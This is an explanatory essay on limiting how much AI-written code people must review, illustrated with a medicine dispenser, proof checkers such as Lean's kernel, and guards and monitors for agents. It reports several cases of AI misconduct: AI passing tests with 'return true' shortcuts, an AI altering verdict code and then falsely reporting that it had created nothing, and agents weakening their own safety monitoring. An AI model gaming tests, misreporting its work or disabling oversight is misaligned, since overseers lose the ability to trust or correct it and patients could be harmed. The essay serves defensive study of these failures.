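| Patient records | 60,000 | Severe: gives a wrong weight or allergy | Yes | No |
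| Network message parser | 15,000 | Severe: misreads an order | Yes | No |
| Scheduling optimiser | 90,000 | Moderate: makes medicines late | Yes | No |
| Activity log | 2,500 | Slight | Yes: it names patients | Yes: shows what happened |
| Tests and release pipeline | 35,000 | None directly | Yes: can replace any program | Yes: defines what counts as working |
| Reports | 40,000 | Slight: wrong stock totals | Yes | No |

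The list of components that could do severe harm covers 132,500 lines of code, the list of those in the trusted base covers 247,500, and the list of those needed for oversight covers 82,500. Only the sign-in and permissions component, with 5,000 lines, is on all three lists. But every component is on at least one, so a team that read every listed component would read the whole program.

Suppose the manufacturer has two people who each spend 40 hours a month reading code, and both read every line at Fagan's rate for systems code, 125 lines an hour. They cover 5,000 lines a month. If 20% of the code changes each month and they forget another 5%, they can keep up with 5,000 / 0.25 = 20,000 lines, which is one-fifteenth of the dispenser's code.

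### Why a combined score would mislead

A fault in the dose-limit check could kill someone, but the check is on only one list. If people narrowed down what to read by giving each component a point for every list it is on and reading the highest scorers, the check would score the same as the reports.

A team that considers only the privacy rule would also underrate the screen. It holds no secrets for long, but a mistake on it can be fatal. *Insulet Corporation Recalls Omnipod 5 Android App due to a Software Error*, a notice from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, describes such a fault in an app that controls an insulin pump. If someone typed ".2" to request 0.2 units of insulin, the app ignored the decimal point and displayed 2 units. If they typed ".20", it could display 20. Anyone who confirmed the figure without noticing could get 10 to 100 times the intended dose. The recall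 covered 28,919 devices in the US, with two reported injuries and no reported deaths. In 2025 the FDA published a recall of the iPhone version, which didn't recognise a comma as a decimal separator, so 0.1 units could become 1.

The disagreement between safety and security over the screen depends partly on the chosen rule. If the rule were "the dispenser releases only what the pharmacist approved for this patient", the screen would be in the trusted base, because it could show one patient's name while requesting another's medicine. The reports and the activity log would fall outside the base. Kang and Jackson, in *Dependability Arguments with Trusted Bases*, also count people and equipment as part of the base. For the rule about doses, these would include the pharmacist, the nurse and the drawer's sensors, none of which appear in a count of code.

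Only the oversight criterion covers the expected results in the tests. The tests never run on the ward, so they can't give anyone the wrong medicine themselves. The release pipeline is in the trusted base because it can install a program that leaks records, but an expected result can't leak anything. However, if an AI makes a mistake in converting micrograms to milligrams and then changes a test's expected result to match, the next version will pass and go to the hospital with the mistake in it.

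Programmers who sort code by risk reach a similar view of tests. *I still care about the code* (2025) weighs a fault's impact, its probability and the chance of detecting it, and says programmers should stay on top of test code at minimum. In *Vibe Coding Design Study*, the programmer ezyang calls reviewing AI-written tests "very high leverage", since somebody has to check that they test the important thing.

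The optimiser is the largest component and perhaps the most sophisticated, but it is in the trusted base only because it can read every patient's prescriptions. The developers could protect those prescriptions with less work by removing that access than by reading the optimiser's 90,000 lines.

### Four treatments

A component's place on a list gives the team a reason to worry about it, and the team can choose the cheapest treatment that deals with that reason. There are four:

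- **Read all of it.** This suits short components whose mistakes are severe or easy to miss, such as the dose-limit check and the activity log.
- **Read the specification and let a machine check the code.** This works when people can state what matters much more briefly than the code does it.
- **Isolate it and bound what it can do.** This suits components that are dangerous mainly because of their access, such as the optimiser.
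- **Test it and leave it unread.** This is reasonable when people would notice a fault and could correct it before it did much harm.

Motor control is a good candidate for a specification and a machine check because, although its 12,000 lines handle speeds, jams and sensors, the rules about releasing medicine are short. One of those rules should stop the rest of the program from bypassing the dose-limit check. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall ICU Medical Plum* (2025) concerns hospital pumps on which a sequence of steps could bypass the maximum-dose alert. Users who needed to adjust a patient's weight or body surface area had to clear the program and start again. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Plum Solo Precision IV Pump* (2026) covered 13,613 of the same company's pumps, which might start a delivery without first showing a dose warning. Someone could read all 500 lines of the dispenser's check,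 find no mistakes and still miss a fault like these. The specification should therefore say that the motor releases nothing until the check has approved that exact order, and that any edit cancels the approval.

A machine can help even when it can't complete a proof. In the proton-beam system, the beam had to stop if someone opened the treatment-room door. Near and colleagues traced this one-sentence rule through a door sensor, several control programs and a bought-in messaging library. Their tool then followed the code from the function that received the open-door signal to the one that inserted a barrier into the beam, and listed the conditions it couldn't settle. People could assess those conditions without reading all 250,000 lines of code.

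ezyang lists several signs that favor leaving code unread, including output that is easy to verify, no stored data and an easy return to an earlier version. The dispenser's reports fit fairly well, provided someone compares the stock totals with the shelves. But returning to an earlier version has to be easy in practice. Users of the log-reading tool that ezyang discusses could in principle run an old version, but most didn't know how.

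### Redesigning the dispenser

The existing design leaves people too much code to read, because severe faults could come from anywhere in the screen or the records. The Phoenix Architecture's *The Gradient of Trust* (2025) recommends designing a system so that more of its code is easy to trust, and moving the rest to the edges of the system, where failures do little harm and are visible and reversible. The developers could apply this to the dispenser by making five changes.

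They first split the screen's code into two parts. A panel of 1,500 lines shows the patient, medicine, dose and unit directly from the approved order and accepts the nurse's confirmation. The other 38,500 lines handle menus, searches and help pages, and cannot draw over the panel or confirm an order.

Next, the pharmacist's computer digitally signs each order. The signature covers the patient, their weight, the medicine, the dose, the unit and the permitted times. A new 1,000-line component checks the signature and the time before the dispenser acts. If the parser, the database or the optimiser changes any signed detail, the signature no longer matches and the dispenser refuses the order.

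The third change divides the patient-records code. A gate of 2,000 lines checks permissions and encrypts and decrypts the records, so the 58,000 lines that store and retrieve them handle only encrypted data. Another new 500-line component sends prescriptions without names to the optimiser and only ward totals to the reports. Finally, the developers separate 3,000 lines from the rest of the test and release code. These lines determine whether a version passes, hold the expected results for dangerous doses and control what goes to the hospital.

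| Component after the redesign | Lines | Treatment | Lines people read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose-limit check | 500 | Read all of it | 500 |
| Signature and time check (new) | 1,000 | Read all of it | 1,000 |
| Sign-in and permissions | 5,000 | Read all of it | 5,000 |
| Activity log | 2,500 | Read all of it | 2,500 |
| Screen: confirmation panel | 1,500 | Read all of it | 1,500 |
| Records: gate | 2,000 | Read all of it | 2,000 |
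| Removal of names (new) | 500 | Read all of it | 500 |
| Release rules and key test results | 3,000 | Read all of it | 3,000 |
| Motor control | 12,000 | Specification and machine check | 600 |
| Network message parser | 15,000 | Specification and machine check | 900 |
| Screen: everything else | 38,500 | Isolate and bound | 0 |
| Records: storage | 58,000 | Isolate and bound | 0 |
| Scheduling optimiser | 90,000 | Isolate and bound | 0 |
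| Other tests and release tools | 32,000 | Test and leave unread | 0 |
| Reports | 40,000 | Test and leave unread | 0 |
| Total | 301,500 | | 17,500 |

The signature protects the orders, but the parser still needs a specification because it could file one patient's information under another's name. The team can check the unread tests by planting known faults in the dispenser's code and seeing whether any test fails.

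The 17,500 lines fit within the budget of 20,000. If the developers had not split the screen and had read all of it, the total would have been 56,000 lines, nearly three times the budget. Splitting the screen makes more difference than any likely increase in reading speed.

These savings depend on assumptions that a real team would have to check. The operating system's supplier has to build the barriers correctly, and a line of specification may take longer to understand than a line of code. The system also depends more on the pharmacist's computer than before. If that computer shows the wrong patient's weight, the order can be wrong even though its signature is valid.

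Kang and Jackson met the same difficulty in a design for copying files between computers. The receiving program compared a fingerprint of the file it had saved with one from the sender, so it shouldn't have needed to trust the network or either computer's storage. But an automated search found a case in which the sender's storage supplied the wrong file at the start, so that storage had to stay in the trusted base. Like the backup app's fingerprints, the design can reveal a bad copy but can't guarantee a good one. The redesigned dispenser has the same limit, because it either gives the approved dose or refuses. A refusal can endanger a patient who needs medicine immediately, so the ward would still need another way to get it.

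A redesign can be worthwhile even if it leaves as many trusted parts as before. Kang and Jackson compared two voting systems with four trusted parts each. The ordinary one relied on a ballot scanner with known weaknesses. The second removed the need to trust the scanner. It let voters check that their ballots were in the count and let anyone recalculate the result, so outsiders could repeat the most important check.

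### How practitioners' rules would sort it

Programmers have proposed simpler rules for deciding what to read, and a common one is to understand the core of a program and let AI handle the shell around it. This works only if the team picks the right core. Many would put the dispenser's scheduling logic in the core and treat the screen, the parser and the tests as shell. Readers would then spend their time on the optimiser and leave some of the most dangerous code unread.

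Anthropic's Claude Code team follows a version of this rule, according to *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026). Named owners manually review the most critical changes to the core, while an AI reviewer increasingly handles the outer layers alone. Cat Wu said the team took more than six months to get there. People reviewed everything at first and stopped reviewing particular files once the AI was catching "100% of the issues there". After an incident, the team adds the changes that caused it to the reviewer's test cases. This is reasonable evidence because it concerns the team's own code, but the 100% can include only issues that somebody eventually found. *Using AI agents in long-lived software projects* rejects AI supervision of AI for critical systems altogether. It cites production failures at Amazon but gives too little detail to show what caused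 them.

Erik Schluntz, a researcher at Anthropic, recommends delegating the "leaf nodes", the features that nothing else depends on. In his 2025 talk, transcribed in sozai.app's *Vibe coding in prod*, he describes a 22,000-line change, written largely by Claude, to the code Anthropic uses for reinforcement learning. People spent days on the requirements and on guiding the model. They concentrated the change in leaf nodes, designed long stress tests and made sure people could verify the inputs and outputs. The system ran offline, so Schluntz was very confident that it posed no security problem. The example shows that the approach can work under favourable conditions, but he does not report whether the code later had faults or needed repairs.

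In the dispenser, this rule would rightly leave the reports to AI. But it would probably also leave the screen and the activity log to AI, because other code usually doesn't depend on them. Nurses and investigators do, which a diagram of the code doesn't show. jc-aiwiki, a site that summarises the talk, adds an exception for anything that touches sign-in, payments, secrets or user data. That exception would cover the screen, but only because it shows patients' names.

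Schluntz chose leaf nodes mainly to contain technical debt, meaning design shortcuts that make later changes harder. He argues that people can't yet measure this debt without reading the code. His rule is a useful addition because none of the three criteria deals with this debt directly. The dispenser's developers could use some of the remaining 2,500 lines of their budget for the interfaces between components, because a poor choice there would complicate almost every later change.

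The security company StrongDM goes much further. Humans on its AI team must neither write code nor review it, according to *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026). The team first relied on ordinary tests, but the AI passed narrow ones with shortcuts such as `return true`. The team now often keeps its test scenarios outside the codebase, where the AI writing the program can't alter them. An AI judges the results, and the team measures the fraction of runs that would probably satisfy a user. To run thousands of scenarios an hour, the team built imitations of the services its software connects to, including Slack and Google Docs.

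StrongDM's software managed people's permissions across such services, according to Willison's *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* (2026). He saw working demonstrations when the three-person team was three months old, so there is some outside evidence that the method produces software. Neither account gives failure rates from customers. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI, but Willison doubts that the approach is worth $20,000 a month. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* argues that the method upsets how people assign responsibility for software, and that regulators are not prepared for it.

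Measuring satisfaction as a fraction would suit the dispenser's optimiser, where it is enough for most schedules to be good. It would be a poor way to decide whether to accept the dose-limit check. If a hospital released 2,000 doses a day and 99.9% were right, two doses a day would be wrong.

Aaron Stannard's *Software 2.0* makes a more limited case for unread code. He rarely reviews the code of his parser, which breaks down commands so that an AI assistant called Netclaw can decide whether to run them without asking. A parsing mistake could let Netclaw run a command the user never allowed. Stannard gives three reasons for leaving the code unread. The parser has a narrow job and reports commands too complex to analyse. He can test it on thousands of real and synthetic examples in under a minute. And because he also owns Netclaw, he finds failures quickly and adds them to the examples. He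 says that most software doesn't meet these conditions and that people should read most AI-written code.

Months of use on thousands of installations support his claim that the parser is useful. But he still sees regressions, and an attacker could look for commands unlike any in his collection. The dispenser's parser also has a narrow job and is easy to test, but its developers can't wait for it to misread orders before they add new examples. That is a good reason to give it a specification and a machine check as well.

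The OpenAI team behind the million-line product follows another rule and organises the code for the AI that will read it next. Automatic checks enforce the boundaries between components. Within each business area, for instance, code may depend on other layers only in a fixed order that runs from basic data types to the screen. The AI has considerable freedom inside these boundaries. Lopopolo estimates that the team built the product in about a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. The team lets most changes through with few obstacles because "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive".

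A hospital can't correct a fatal dose, so the dispenser's developers would need stricter release rules. They could still use automatic boundary checks like OpenAI's, for example to reject any change that lets the optimiser send commands to the motor. The AI also wrote the checks at OpenAI, but people would have to read the dispenser's checks, because a fault in them could let the AI remove a boundary without anyone noticing.

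## Small checkers for finished work

In the redesigned dispenser, people read a 600-line specification of the motor control, and a machine checks 12,000 lines of code against it. If an AI wrote both the code and the argument that the code is correct, people need a reason to trust the result of this check. One solution is to make the AI deliver a certificate, a record of the steps that establish a claim, detailed enough for a simple program called the checker to test each one. If any step fails, the checker rejects the result. People only have to understand the claim and the checker, even if the AI is enormous, faulty or dishonest.

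### Programs that carry a proof

Proof-carrying code applies this idea to programs from strangers. A supplier sends a program with a proof that it is safe to run, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003) tried to build the smallest useful checker of this kind. They counted a program on a Sparc processor as safe if it never executes an illegal instruction or uses memory outside a given range. To rely on this checker, the recipient has to trust 2,668 lines.

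| Part | Lines |
|---|---|
| Description of the processor's instructions | 1,465 |
| Rules of logic and arithmetic | 295 |
| Definition of "safe" | 105 |
| Parser that reads these definitions | 428 |
| Code that stores and checks proofs | 278 |
| Input, output and other code | 97 |

At Fagan's rate of 125 lines an hour for systems code, one person could read all of this in about 21 hours. By comparison, the systems that ran Java programs at the time had between 50,000 and 200,000 lines that people had to trust.

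The checker can be small because it only has to confirm that each step of a proof follows one of a few fixed rules. Finding a proof can take great ingenuity, and the software that does so is often "large and ugly", as Appel and colleagues put it.

The researchers did add code where it helped people read the rest. The checker stores its definitions as a network of 22,270 small records, which nobody could realistically read. They added a 428-line parser so that people can read the same definitions as 1,865 lines of logic.

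Those definitions make up 70% of the trusted lines, and a mistake in them would be serious. Appel and colleagues warn that "an accurate checker does no good if it checks the wrong theorem." The supplier may write the proof, but the recipient has to choose the statement and every definition it depends on, because a supplier who could redefine "safe" could make any program pass. The proof covers only the chosen rule, so a payroll program that pays everyone twice can still count as safe.

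### A certificate checked by hand

Many security analyses rely on solvers, which are programs that search for values meeting a set of conditions. As with the delivery route, people can easily check any values a solver finds, but if it answers that none exist, they have nothing to inspect. A certificate can fill this gap, as a small example from Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, illustrates. Suppose that an attack is possible only if two settings, x and y, meet four conditions:

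1. x is true or y is true.
2. x is true or y is false.
3. x is false or y is true.
4. x is false or y is false.

The solver answers that no values work, and its certificate adds two steps:

5. x is true (use 1, then 2).
6. Contradiction (use 5, then 3, then 4).

To test step 5, the checker sets x to false. Condition 1 then makes y true, which breaks condition 2, so x must be true. To test step 6, the checker starts with the result of step 5, that x is true. Condition 3 then makes y true, which breaks condition 4. No values meet all four conditions, so the attack is impossible.

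The instructions in brackets keep the checker simple by listing which earlier lines to use and in what order, so it never has to search. With two settings it could try all four combinations, but with 100 settings there are more than 10³⁰. Certificates for large problems can be very long, and the largest in Philipp's tests took up 4.6 gigabytes.

If the solver had listed only condition 1 for step 5, the checker would have set y to true, found no contradiction and rejected the certificate, even though the claim is correct. Such a rejection wastes work but does not mislead anyone, so it is tolerable as long as the checker never accepts a false claim.

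### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The clearest example of people relying on checkers is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released its 17 million lines on 20 November 2026. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that he released no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

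The proof is in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Lean includes a lot of complicated software for constructing proofs, but this software outputs an explicit proof, which a small component called the kernel then checks. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the system's soundness therefore doesn't depend on this software being correct.

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on Xena, with four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof: does the formal statement match the intended theorem, does the code compile, does it prove that exact statement, and does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel? The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the day after the release, answers all four and certifies the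 proof as correct.

The formal statement was the part people had to understand, and in Lean it fits on one line. The statement is that every complex number s at which the Riemann zeta function equals zero has real part ½, unless s is 1 or a negative even integer. Alpöge did not write this statement. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.

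On the second question, dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. To answer the third, volunteers put the statement in a separate file that depended only on Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved that statement, so the proof did not rely on a changed definition.

For the fourth question, people ran the kernel and several other checkers, written in different programming languages. The checkers read an inert export, a file that contains the proof but no code for them to run, which protected them from any malicious code in the original files. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in Lean's manual, the Lean Language Reference, classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious.

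*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the exported proof takes up 61.6 gigabytes. One independent checker, nanoda, accepted it after 28 minutes on a large computer, and another, con-leche, took just over three minutes. An older version of con-leche gave no verdict because it did not support one kind of definition in the proof.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that six checkers accepted it. Someone reading 200 lines an hour could finish that version in 380 hours instead of 85,000, but compact proofs are probably much harder to read than ordinary code.

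People knew what the code proved, and experts understood how the checkers worked, but there was not yet a full, readable account of why the theorem is true. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page draft guide with help from three AI systems, but it derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen statements it does not prove.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician writing before the Riemann proof, says he believes results checked in Lean but calls doing so "basically an appeal to authority". In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he argues that he does not know a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. Friedman is right that most people have to trust whoever wrote the checkers. But anyone whose computer has about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the check on the Riemann proof, so the check is a much better authority than a famous mathematician's word.

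The check is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but mathematicians who want to use the proof's ideas elsewhere need to understand it. Similarly, a verified software component can do its job even if nobody understands how, but when that job changes, people may have to rely on AI to alter the component and prove it correct again.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

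Not every AI-generated proof comes with a statement that experts have already vetted. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some of them with Lean code. Buzzard counted 290 results with such code and found that in around 38 cases, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries. Someone told that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily think the checker had confirmed the main result.

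A statement can also look right and be wrong. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that says aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. The kernel would reject any attempted proof, and that failure might lead people to the mistake. A mistake that makes a statement true but too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the kernel will accept the proof.

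Long statements are harder to check. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The theorem's formal statement relies on around 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

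A Lean proof can make a different argument from the written proof it accompanies, though readers may also assume that the two match. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, warn that an AI translating a written proof into Lean can change the argument to get Lean to accept it. They report such a mismatch in OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Lean proof still establishes the statement in the Lean code, but it doesn't show that the written argument is sound. Software teams can make a similar mistake by verifying a simplified model of a program and then trusting the program itself.

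### The false proof that passed two checkers

Checkers can have bugs too. The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean, produced with AI assistance. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that it passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda.

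The disproof was false, and it had passed because of two unrelated bugs. The kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions, so an invalid expression there could go unnoticed. Nanoda did check that part, but a different bug let this expression through. Nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug before anyone reported the kernel's. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI had seen the report about nanoda.

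Even when two checkers' mistakes are independent, people can't safely multiply their error rates to estimate how often both will accept a bad proof. That calculation assumes proofs are chosen at random, but an AI that keeps trying until a proof passes may find the rare proof that exploits a bug in each checker.

On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the kernel bug. The developers posted a fix within an hour. With help from an AI specialised in security, they found and fixed more mistakes in the kernel, all of which nanoda caught. They also made Lean's online comparison service run nanoda by default and began tracking its updates daily.

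A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its developers had copied that part of the kernel's design. Checkers can therefore share bugs even when they are written in different programming languages.

Some people suggested blocking the route by which the invalid definition had reached the kernel. Lean's creator, de Moura, rejected this because the kernel itself has to catch bad definitions, however they reach it. Otherwise people would have to trust the software that constructs proofs as well as the small kernel that checks them.

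By November, the checkers con-leche and con-ron came with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) shows that, for a broad class of statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, Lean can prove exactly what standard set theory can prove with an added assumption about very large infinite sets. Few mathematicians would worry much about that assumption. People still have to trust the compiler that builds the checker and the computer that runs it.

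### Checkers written by AI

Philipp, who works at the security company secunet, wanted to know whether AI could write the checkers too. In the "farm" he describes, AI agents, most of them running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote every proof and every line of code. For each kind of certificate, they wrote a specification in Isabelle, a proof assistant like Lean, and proved that a simple checker met it. In most cases they also wrote a faster checker in Rust and verified it with a tool called Verus. Verus relies on a solver, so the farm used its own checkers to check the solver's answers, including those about the checkers' code.

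The agents wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust. A person reviewed 5,084 lines, which were the specifications and line-by-line copies of them for Verus. At 200 lines an hour, that review takes about 25 hours, while reviewing all the lines would take 660. After the review, the farm froze the specifications so that the agents writing the code couldn't change them.

Philipp still had to trust some code that no person had read. About 8,500 lines handled input and output, including parsers that read the problems and code that printed the verdicts. Another 1,357 lines enforced the farm's rules. He relied on tests and second implementations to find mistakes in this code. He also had to trust Isabelle's kernel, several compilers and the part of Verus that translates Rust programs.

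The farm certified all 3,726 solver answers that Verus needed for 20 programs. The programs were Philipp's own examples and the checkers themselves, so the result may not carry over to other people's code. The project also found that three existing proof checkers accepted proofs they should have rejected. One of them, drat-trim, read `-010` as −8 instead of −10 because it treated numbers with a leading zero as base eight. It then found a contradiction that wasn't in the original problem. A small checker is easier to get right, but it still needs careful examination.

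To test the farm, Philipp planted defects and recorded whether its automatic checks accepted them.

| Planted defect | Planted | Accepted at first | Accepted after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False certificate | 5 | 0 | No repair needed |
| Fault in translating a program for the solver | 39 | 0 | No repair needed |
| Change to a frozen specification | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Hidden way to skip part of a proof | 4 | 2 | 0 |
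| Test that tests nothing | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Altered code for printing the verdict | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The verified checkers accepted none of the five false certificates. That is a small sample, but in a separate test two of the checkers also rejected about 3,200 bad proofs. The ordinary code and procedures around the checkers did much worse, accepting 14 of 17 defects.

Philipp found six leaks in all. The protection for frozen specifications covered only some ways of changing them. The tool that looked for skipped proofs had two blind spots, and nothing detected empty tests. The check on translation worked, but no rule required agents to run it. A verified checker could also correctly reject a certificate while altered output code reported success. One AI attacker made this last kind of change and then stated in its final report that it had created nothing.

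Philipp repaired all six leaks, and the farm then stopped every planted defect. But he designed the repairs with those defects in mind, and two new variants had got past his first repair to the output code. The enforcement tools also run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent could deliberately disable them. Independent reviewers might find more gaps, since an earlier part of the farm failed four reviews even though its own validator reported full success each time.

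Even perfect enforcement would miss flaws that the specification allows. One specification in the farm requires only that if the checker accepts a certificate, the conditions have no solution. A program can meet this requirement and still reject every certificate, secretly reject certain valid ones, or send a copy of its input somewhere else. Philipp did not build such programs, but he argues that only a review of the specification could exclude them. A reviewer could add a requirement to accept every valid certificate, and another to limit where the program may send data.

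### Which work allows such checking

Certificates used to take too much labor to be practical for most work. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took around 20 work-years, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile it, and he needed a machine with 96 processor cores. Checking a large proof can still take considerable computing power, but the people who check it no longer have to read or write the steps.

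To check ordinary software this way, people first need a claim precise enough to prove. Cryptographic code often allows one because its calculations have exact mathematical definitions. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, translated such code from Rust into Lean. An AI then proved two theorems about a function that controls one stage of a calculation, including that its result never exceeds a set maximum. Lean's kernel checked both proofs, but people still wrote the specifications, chose the mathematical concepts and had to trust the translation into Lean. One of the translation tools has known gaps for some kinds of Rust code, and the team avoided such code.

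When nobody has a precise specification for a whole program, it may be enough to prove that the code follows one safety rule. In *Proof-Carrying Code Completions*, Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford (2024) let a user choose such a rule once and apply it to any number of pieces of AI-written code. In their trial, GPT-4 wrote a function to add a file name to a folder's path, with a rule against names that lead outside the folder. Its first attempt passed and cost about 11 cents. But this was a single easy task, and the user had to trust a full program verifier instead of a small checker.

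In the dispenser, a short program could check that a proposed schedule gives every patient each medicine within the permitted times. If the optimiser reported that no such schedule existed, the program could check that too, provided the optimiser supplied a certificate. The program could not check whether the pharmacist had chosen the right times or whether nurses would find the screen clear, because neither question has an exact definition to test against.

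The work must also be finished before it is checked, and people must be able to wait for the check. The dispenser can reject a bad schedule before using it. But if an AI agent sends commands to the motor while nurses are waiting, there may be nothing complete to check until the drawer has already opened.

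## Small guards and barriers for running software

When an AI agent pays bills or sends commands to a motor, people can make every action pass through a guard, a small program that can block it. They can also use isolation, barriers that stop one component from reading or changing another, or from using up the resources another needs. Guards and barriers don't have to check whether an agent's plan is sensible, so they can stay small even when the agent is very large.

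### Three conditions for a guard

In 1972, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share computers, but commercial operating systems could not stop a user who could write programs from seizing control of the machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) recommended a "reference monitor", which checks every attempt to use a file, program or device against a list of what each user or program may do. In the medicine dispenser, such a list could let the scheduling optimiser read prescriptions but not run the motor.

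The guard has to be tamper-proof, every action has to go through it, and it has to be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

A guard can't reliably restrain an agent that can alter the guard or its list. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A company can reduce this risk by running the guard on a separate computer where the agent has no account.

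If some actions bypass the guard, an attacker will look for them. Anderson describes a Honeywell computer whose hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But to read or write files, a program had to call the operating system, GCOS III, which did most of its work with that check suspended. Any software that runs with the checks off is in effect part of the guard, so people have to examine it just as carefully.

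Treating all of GCOS III as the guard would break the third condition. With its supporting software it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. Even if each took no longer to read than a line of ordinary systems code, one person would need 1,600 to 2,400 hours to go through them once. When people can't analyse a guard completely, they can hire experts to attack it, but Anderson thought little of this as evidence. If the experts break in, they have found a flaw, and if they fail, nobody knows whether the system is secure. (In 1972 the question hadn't come up, because every known team had got in.)

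Much of today's monitoring of AI agents doesn't meet these conditions. In February 2026, Anthropic described an AI supervisor for its employees' coding agents. For more than 90% of employees, the supervisor ran on at least 10% of code edits and commands. It raised about 10,000 flags a week. Other AI models filtered and summarised these flags, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. In a test, the supervisor caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks. It is useful for discovering what agents are doing, but it can't stop actions it doesn't examine.

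Asking a person to approve every action meets the second condition in theory, but Anthropic found that its employees were not very cautious when reviewing actions, probably because nearly all the actions were harmless. Most of them also let their agents change code and run simple commands without asking.

### Which rules a guard can enforce

Even a perfect guard can't enforce every rule. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out the limits of guards that monitor a program step by step and stop it when its next step would break a rule. Such a guard can record what the program has done, but it has no information about what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

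Write s for one run of the program, and p(s) for the statement that run s is acceptable. A guard of this kind can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

1. It judges each run separately. The program obeys the rule if p(s) is true of every run s that it can produce.
2. Later steps can't repair a violation. If p is false of the steps so far, it is false of every run that begins with them.
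3. Every violation shows after a finite number of steps. If p(s) is false, p is already false of some finite beginning of s.

"Send no messages after reading a file" meets all three. The guard begins in a state called "nothing read" and switches to "file read" the first time the program opens a file. From then on it blocks any attempt to send a message. It needs to store only one fact, but it has to recognise every way of sending a message, and Schneider warns that some may be buried deep in the program.

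Secrecy in the strict sense fails the first condition. Suppose a program reads a patient's diagnosis and then sends the word "yes". The message reveals something about the diagnosis only if the program would have sent a different message for a different diagnosis. A guard can't check this because it observes only the run that happened. People can enforce a stricter rule instead, such as the ban on all messages after reading a file, but that also blocks harmless messages.

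Guaranteed service fails the third condition. However long a nurse has been waiting for the dispenser to respond, it might still respond at the next step, so there is no moment at which the rule "the nurse eventually gets an answer" has been broken. A ten-second deadline creates such a moment, but the guard still can't enforce it, because refusing actions doesn't stop time from passing. Schneider makes a similar point about a seller who has taken a customer's money. A guard can stop the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but the seller can comply by doing nothing. To guarantee the service, people need another component that can provide it, such as a backup.

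Guards for separate rules combine easily. An action goes ahead only if every guard allows it, so people can write and read a long policy as several short ones.

### A guard for payments

Suppose an AI agent pays a company's bills, and the guard sees each request, which contains an amount, a recipient and an invoice number.

| Rule | What the guard needs to know | Can it enforce the rule? |
|---|---|---|
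| No payment above $1,000 | The amount | Yes |
| No more than $5,000 in any 24 hours | The amounts and times of recent payments | Yes |
| No payment to a recipient whom staff haven't approved | The list of approved recipients | Yes |
| The agent eventually pays every genuine bill | What the agent will do in future | No |
| No fraudulent payments | Whether the bill is genuine | Not from the request |

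The first rule does little by itself, because the agent can split a payment of $50,000 into fifty payments of $1,000. The second rule prevents that. If the agent goes wrong and nobody notices for 30 days, the company can lose about $150,000, which is a lot but can be calculated in advance.

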